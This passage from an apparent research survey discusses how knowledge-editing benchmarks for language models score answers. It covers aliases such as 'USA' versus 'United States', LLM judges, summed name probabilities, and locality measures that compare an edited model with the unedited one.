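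A judge can also agree with human raters on most outputs and still fail on aliases. If 5% of outputs use an alias and the judge rejects all of them, it can agree with the raters on the other 95%.

### Ways to reduce these errors

The most direct way to handle false reference answers is to tell the judge to treat the new fact as true. The rubric by Ye and colleagues similarly distinguishes the new fact from the original one and requires a score of zero for answers based on the original. An evaluator could also hide the subject's name, for example by writing "this person is a citizen of". The judge could then still compare "USA" with "United States" but couldn't use stored knowledge about the subject.

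Neither approach guarantees correct verdicts, so it makes sense to test the judge on answers whose correct verdicts are known. For the running example, these could be "United States", "USA", "North America", "United Kingdom" and "Portugal". The evaluator would submit them once for a person who is American and once for a counterfactual edit. If the judge accepts "USA" in the first case but rejects it in the second, the false reference likely caused the rejection.

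Human raters should check aliases separately instead of relying on a random sample, which may contain very few. More than one rater per answer would also help. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues used a single annotator and note that they can't separate that person's habits from the judge's errors.

Researchers can keep scores comparable by using the same version of the judge and the same prompt each time. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues ran open-weight judges on their own machines and published the revision of each model. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces random variation when a judge runs on a company's servers, but the company may still replace the model.

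The last option is to use string matching first and send only the rejected answers to the judge. If $m$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is the judge's verdict in the same form, the score for an answer is

$$\text{score} = m + (1 - m)\,v$$

Sending the judge only the answers that exact match rejects worked in the extractive study because exact match there compares the whole answer with the reference, so it rarely accepts a wrong one. This is riskier when the matching step searches for the reference inside longer text. That search would accept "United States of America, Portugal", and the answer would not reach the judge.

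Using string matching before the judge can also bring back a bias against aliases. Suppose an edited model names the right country in all 100 answers, 80 times as "United States" and 20 times as "USA", and the judge wrongly rejects a quarter of correct answers because the reference is false. If the judge grades every answer, the score is 75%. With string matching first, all 80 exact matches pass and the judge accepts 15 of the other 20, so the score is 95%. This is closer to the true score of 100%, but all the remaining errors are on "USA", and an editing method that made the model always repeat the target string would score 100%.

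## When another name should count as a correct answer

Scoring with either an alias list or a judge requires choosing which names to accept. If the editor received "United States" and the model answers "USA", the right score depends on the purpose of the edit. Researchers have taken different positions on this, often only implicitly through their scoring methods.

### Three positions

One position is that only the requested string should count as correct. The usual scores for zsRE and CounterFact imply this because they check the model against a single new answer, though this may reflect convenience more than principle. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) take the position explicitly in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. They edit definitions, such as what a publisher is, and describe an exact match with the target as the ultimate goal.

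The best argument for this position is that some uses need a fixed form. A program that reads a country field may accept "United States" and reject "USA". Sometimes the edit is meant to change the name itself. Swaziland became Eswatini in 2018, and someone might edit a model to use the new name. If the test accepted any name for the country, a model that still wrote "Swaziland" would pass.

Park, Kim and Jo (2025) also defend exact match in *SUIT*, which describes an editor that confines its changes to the directions inside the model that matter most for the edited fact. They prefer exact match to comparing probabilities because it is stricter and closer to real use, where a new fact only helps if the model writes it. That is a good reason to score what the model writes, but not to accept only one spelling, because a user who reads "USA" has also learned the new fact.

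The opposite position is to credit any name of the same entity, because an edit changes the object of a triple, and that object is an entity, such as a country, rather than a particular name for it. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, make this distinction when measuring what unedited models know, by treating the entity as a hidden variable and its names as observable text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, object to tests that accept "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" but not "MIT". MQuAKE and RippleEdits imply the same position by accepting aliases.

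Crediting any name for the new answer also removes an incentive to suppress its other names. However, someone has to decide what counts as a name, and alias lists and judges are both sometimes wrong.

The remaining option is to report the two scores separately. None of the four common benchmarks does this, and I infer the option from related practice. Park and colleagues report exact match and the likelihood comparison in separate tables. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, MEMIT scored 76.2% by exact match and 90.8% by likelihood. But both criteria use the same target string, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of accepting aliases.

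Reporting separate scores for the string and the entity seems the best default for research, because readers can then use the score that fits their purpose. Suppose one editor gets 90% on both, while another gets 70% for the string and 95% for the entity. The first is better for filling in forms and the second for answering people's questions. A single score would hide that 25% of the second editor's answers name the right country in another way.

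### Four tests for a proposed name

An entity score needs a way to decide which names to accept. Four questions cover most cases:

1. Does the name refer to the same entity in this context?
2. Does it have the same level of detail?
3. Is it valid at the relevant date?
4. Does it fit the form that the prompt calls for?

The table applies them to the prompt "X is a citizen of", with "United States" as the reference answer. It ignores a missing "the", which "United States" also needs to fit this prompt.

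| Answer | Same entity | Same detail | Valid now | Fits the prompt | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| America | Yes, after "citizen of" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American | No, a nationality | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Washington | No, a city or a state | No, narrower | Yes | Yes | No |
| North America | No, a continent | No, broader | Yes | Poorly | No |

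"USA" would be wrong if the prompt required the country's full official name. "America" is acceptable in a prompt about citizenship because people are citizens of countries, so it can't mean the continent. It would be a poor answer to a question about which landmass Brazil belongs to.

"American" expresses the right fact in the wrong form for the citizenship prompt. It would fit naturally after "X's nationality is", where "United States" would be awkward. A strict evaluator might reject "American" for the citizenship prompt but record that the model seems to have learned the edit.

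"Washington" can stand for the US government, as in "talks between Lisbon and Washington", but nobody is a citizen of Washington in that sense. The answer may still indicate that the edit connected X with the country. "North America" correctly locates the country, but a reader can't tell from it whether X is American, Canadian or Mexican.

The date doesn't matter for these five names, but it does for others. "Swaziland" still identifies the right country today, so it could count as correct for a question about which country someone comes from, but not for one about the country's current name. "Soviet Union" is a harder case because it was a different state from Russia, not an old name for it, so the two answers aren't interchangeable for a question about citizenship in 1980.

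A benchmark should list accepted names for each question rather than for each entity. Wikidata attaches aliases to the entity, so a benchmark that copies them will accept the same names regardless of the prompt. Reviewing the list once for each relation, such as citizenship or nationality, would fix much of this without a separate check for every subject, though dates would still need to be checked for each fact.

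### Answers between a match and a failure

Some answers are neither a match nor a plain failure. Wang and colleagues sort the definitions that edited models write into five classes, labelled A to E. The last column adds equivalents from the running example:

| Class | Output | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Matches the target exactly | United States |
| B | Has the same meaning in different words | USA |
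| C | Overlaps with the target but differs in meaning | North America |
| D | Keeps the original meaning | Portugal |
| E | Has neither meaning | United Kingdom |

In the class B example, the target is "pure chemical substance consisting of two or more different chemical elements", and the model's output describes "100% pure chemical compounds" composed of two or more elements. Human reviewers accept such answers. In the class C example, the target describes an organization that produces and transmits radio and television programmes, but the model's output describes the process of planning one.

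The string score is the share of answers in class A, and the entity score is the share in classes A and B together. Class C answers would get no credit under either score, but counting them separately would show how often an edit came close.

The boundaries between classes take some judgment. "United Kingdom" shares a word with "United States", so a reader who went by wording might put it in class C and rank it above "Spain". For names, the overlap has to be in meaning. One published example is also debatable. An edit gives a beach volleyball player the definition "prospective recipient of an award or position", and the model then describes someone with the potential to play beach volleyball. Wang and colleagues count this as keeping the original meaning, but "potential" may well come from "prospective".

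Automatic scoring reduces the classes to three values. GPT-4 gives 1 if the output is close in meaning to the target, −1 if it is close to the original definition, and 0 if it is close to neither. On 50 outputs, its scores differed from a human reviewer's in three cases, and the two agreed on all 25 outputs that received a 1. The scale suits definitions, which average about 13 tokens and can rarely be expected to be repeated word for word by a model. It is less suitable for names because it combines classes A and B, so it can't provide the string score.

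### Adding up the names

The same rule can apply to probabilities, without sampling any text. Suppose an edited model gives these invented values after "X is a citizen of", again ignoring "the":

| Answer begins with | Probability | Added to the US total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| United States of America | 0.05, already in the 0.30 | 0 |
| USA | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| America | 0.05 | 0.05 |
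| Portugal | 0.35 | |

The target string alone has a probability of 0.30, below the old answer's 0.35, so the usual likelihood comparison would count the edit as a failure. The country's names have a combined probability of 0.60, which is higher than the old answer's. Adding "United States of America" as a separate name would raise the total to 0.65 by counting the same 0.05 twice.

For an entity $E$ and a prompt $x$, the score is

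$$S(E \mid x) = \sum_{a \in N(E)} P(a \mid x)$$

Here $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the continuation begins with the name $a$. The set $N(E)$ contains the accepted names, except those that begin with another accepted name. No continuation can then begin with two names in the set, so we can add their probabilities.

Whether two names overlap depends on their tokens, not their letters. "USA" begins with the letters of "US", but if each is a single token, an answer that starts with one doesn't start with the other, so both probabilities belong in the sum. If a tokenizer splits "USA" into "US" and "A", the probability of "US" already includes that of "USA", and adding both would count "USA" twice. A real calculation would also need names with "the", such as "the United States".

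The sum can still include some wrong answers. For example, a continuation that begins with "United States" might turn out to be "United States Virgin Islands" or "United States and Portugal". If such continuations are common, an evaluator can subtract their probabilities or apply the end-of-string correction mentioned earlier.

Dong and colleagues use a more general sum. In simplified notation, with $\gamma_j$ for each name of the object $o$,

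$$P(o \mid x) = \sum_{j} P(\gamma_j \mid x)\, P(o \mid \gamma_j)$$

The extra factor is the probability that the name refers to this entity. It would be close to 1 for "USA" and lower for "Georgia", which is both a country and a US state, so ambiguous names get partial weight instead of being fully accepted or rejected. But the factor depends only on the name, so "Georgia" would get the same weight in a question about countries as in one about US states. The four tests avoid this problem because they depend on the prompt. Dong and colleagues' formula also requires names that can't occur together, so the rule about overlapping names applies to it too.

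They then compare the sum with two baselines, which separate knowledge of the fact from a general tendency to give a common answer:

$$\text{KaRR} = \sqrt{\frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid s)} \cdot \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid r)}}$$

KaRR, the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio, uses two ratios. The denominator of the first is the probability of the object when the prompt names the subject $s$ but the relation varies. The denominator of the second is the probability of the object when the prompt gives the relation $r$ but the subject varies. Such baselines would be useful in editing. If a model names the United States with probability 0.60 for X but 0.20 for people in general, the second ratio is 3. If the edit has raised the probability to 0.60 for everyone, the ratio is 1, and the model has learned nothing specific about X from the edit.

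On 410 facts, KaRR's rank correlation with human assessments was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for a method that checks whether the model's top prediction matches a single expected answer. KaRR also varies the subject's name and the wording of the relation, so the improvement can't be attributed to object aliases alone. A simpler method that used the same aliases and wordings reached 0.32.

Whether a model writes an answer depends on the decoding method as well as the summed probability of the answer's names. In the example, a model that samples its answers would name the United States 60% of the time. Under greedy decoding, it would probably write "Portugal" every time, because "Portugal" has a probability of 0.35 and "United" has little more than 0.30. An evaluator should therefore report both the summed probability and a score for generated text.

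### Aliases of the old answer

Other names for the old answer should count too. Suppose the values above came from the reverse edit, which was meant to change X's citizenship from the United States to Portugal. The usual comparison would count the edit as a success because "Portugal" has a probability of 0.35 and "United States" has 0.30. Yet the model still names the old country 60% of the time, because that probability is divided among several names and the comparison includes only one of them.

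A fair comparison sums the names on both sides. With $S'$ for the edited model, the edit succeeds if

$$S'(E_{\text{new}} \mid x) > S'(E_{\text{old}} \mid x)$$

The lists of accepted names for the old and new answers should be about equally complete. If a benchmark had ten names for the new answer and one for the old, the comparison would favour the edit.

Checks on generated text have the same weakness. A program that tests whether "Portugal" has disappeared from the output will miss "the Portuguese Republic". Class D covers such cases because it depends on the original meaning rather than the original words.

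Aliases of the old answer can also affect which facts are tested. Park and colleagues keep a CounterFact entry only if the unedited model generates the stored old answer, so that each edit changes a fact the model had already learned. If the match must be exact, this filter drops facts for which the model gives the right answer under another name. The remaining facts will tend to be those whose answer has one dominant name, where aliases cause the least trouble.

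### Locality

Many locality tests also compare the model's output with a reference string. In zsRE, for example, the edited model should still answer "Hugo Weaving" when asked who played Desmond Doss's father in *Hacksaw Ridge*. This measures preservation only if the model gave that answer before the edit.

Liu and colleagues checked how often it did. They took 2,000 locality questions from each of two datasets, had the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer them, and used GPT-5-nano to judge whether each answer agreed with the reference. They then applied the usual locality scores to the same unedited model:

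| Questions | Share of questions | Whole reference matched | More lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, model agrees | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| zsRE, model disagrees | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% |
| CounterFact, model agrees | 51% | 35.7% | 97.6% |
| CounterFact, model disagrees | 49% | 0.0% | 81.2% |

The more lenient score is token accuracy for zsRE and the likelihood comparison for CounterFact. An unedited model has preserved everything, so a sound locality test would give it 100% in every row. On zsRE, however, its output almost never matches the whole reference, even when the model knows the answer. Token accuracy is too lenient because it gives partial credit for predictable later tokens, which makes the score nearly as high for facts the model doesn't know as for those it does.

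Aliases are probably only a small part of the reason the match rate was 0.5%, although Park and colleagues use one, "MIT", to illustrate the problem. They found that Llama 3 often answers zsRE questions in full sentences. Its first token was "the" 4,902 times, for example. When asked which airport China United Airlines is part of, the model may write a sentence beginning with the airline's name, while the reference is just "Beijing Nanyuan Airport". The match rate was much higher on CounterFact, whose prompts are unfinished sentences that a model naturally completes with a name.

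#### A score that rises with the damage

A reference can even reward an editor for changing unrelated answers. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 at once and compared token accuracy on the locality questions with the share of questions on which the model's top first token stayed the same:

| Editor | Token accuracy | First token unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 100% |
| MEMIT | 43.3% | 46.0% |
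| AlphaEdit | 45.3% | 32.6% |
| PMET | 47.8% | 13.1% |
| AdaEdit | 48.0% | 13.8% |

AdaEdit, another relative of MEMIT, has the highest token accuracy of the ten editors tested, even though it changed the first token on 86% of the questions. All four editors in the table score higher than the unedited model. A likely reason is that the edits taught the model to answer any question of this kind with a short name, like the reference answers. If so, some of the changed first tokens reflect a new style of answer rather than lost knowledge.

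The editors' rankings were also unstable between CounterFact and zsRE. The rank correlation was 0.28 for whole-reference matches and −0.09 for the more lenient scores, compared with 0.97 for the unchanged first token.

#### Comparing the model with itself

Liu and colleagues propose to drop the reference and compare the edited model with the unedited one. One of their measures is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the first token of the answer. The other is the share of the $k$ most likely tokens that stay the same:

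$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|T_k \cap T'_k|}{k}$$

$T_k$ and $T'_k$ are the sets of top $k$ tokens before and after the edit. With $k = 1$, this is the measure in the last column of the table above. A larger $k$ gives a finer scale but ignores the order of the tokens. If "Portugal" and "United" swapped places within the top five for another Portuguese citizen, the overlap would still be 100%, even if the top answer had changed.

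The idea of comparing a model with itself isn't new. Wang and colleagues had already defined locality as unchanged predictions in 2024. Park and colleagues adopted it for zsRE because the alternative left them with almost no data. When they kept only entries for which the unedited Llama 3 gave the reference answers, including on the locality questions, 144 of 19,086 remained. They therefore record the unedited model's own response and check whether the edited model reproduces its first one to four tokens exactly. After 1,000 edits, the results were:

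| Model and editor | First token kept | First four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 30.1% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 31.2% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3, SUIT | 51.9% | 39.8% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 94.4% | 41.6% |
| GPT-J, SUIT | 99.3% | 61.6% |

This tests preservation better than comparison with a reference answer the model never gave, and SUIT's lead holds at every length. But the first four tokens may not include the answer. In the airline example, they would probably cover only "China United Airlines is", so an edit that changed the airport would still pass. The divergence and overlap measures have the same limit because they use only the first token. GPT-J's results also suggest that its first tokens carry little information. With AlphaEdit, its first two tokens stayed the same in 94.1% of cases, but its first three did so in only 50.5%.

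Aliases also cause problems when a test compares a model's answers before and after an edit. Suppose Y is an American whom the edit shouldn't affect. Before the edit, the model gives "USA" 0.50 and "United States" 0.30 for Y. Afterwards, it gives "USA" 0.10 and "United States" 0.70. The first token of the top answer has changed, so the tests by Park and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues would both record damage. But the probabilities of the two names add up to 0.80 both times, so the model's knowledge of Y's citizenship is intact.

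The change is still worth recording, because it would mean that training on one spelling for X had altered how the model names the country when asked about other people. An evaluator could report the share of locality questions on which the wording stayed the same and the share on which the entity stayed the same. For answers in full sentences, a judge could decide whether the two models' replies name the same entity, without needing a reference answer.
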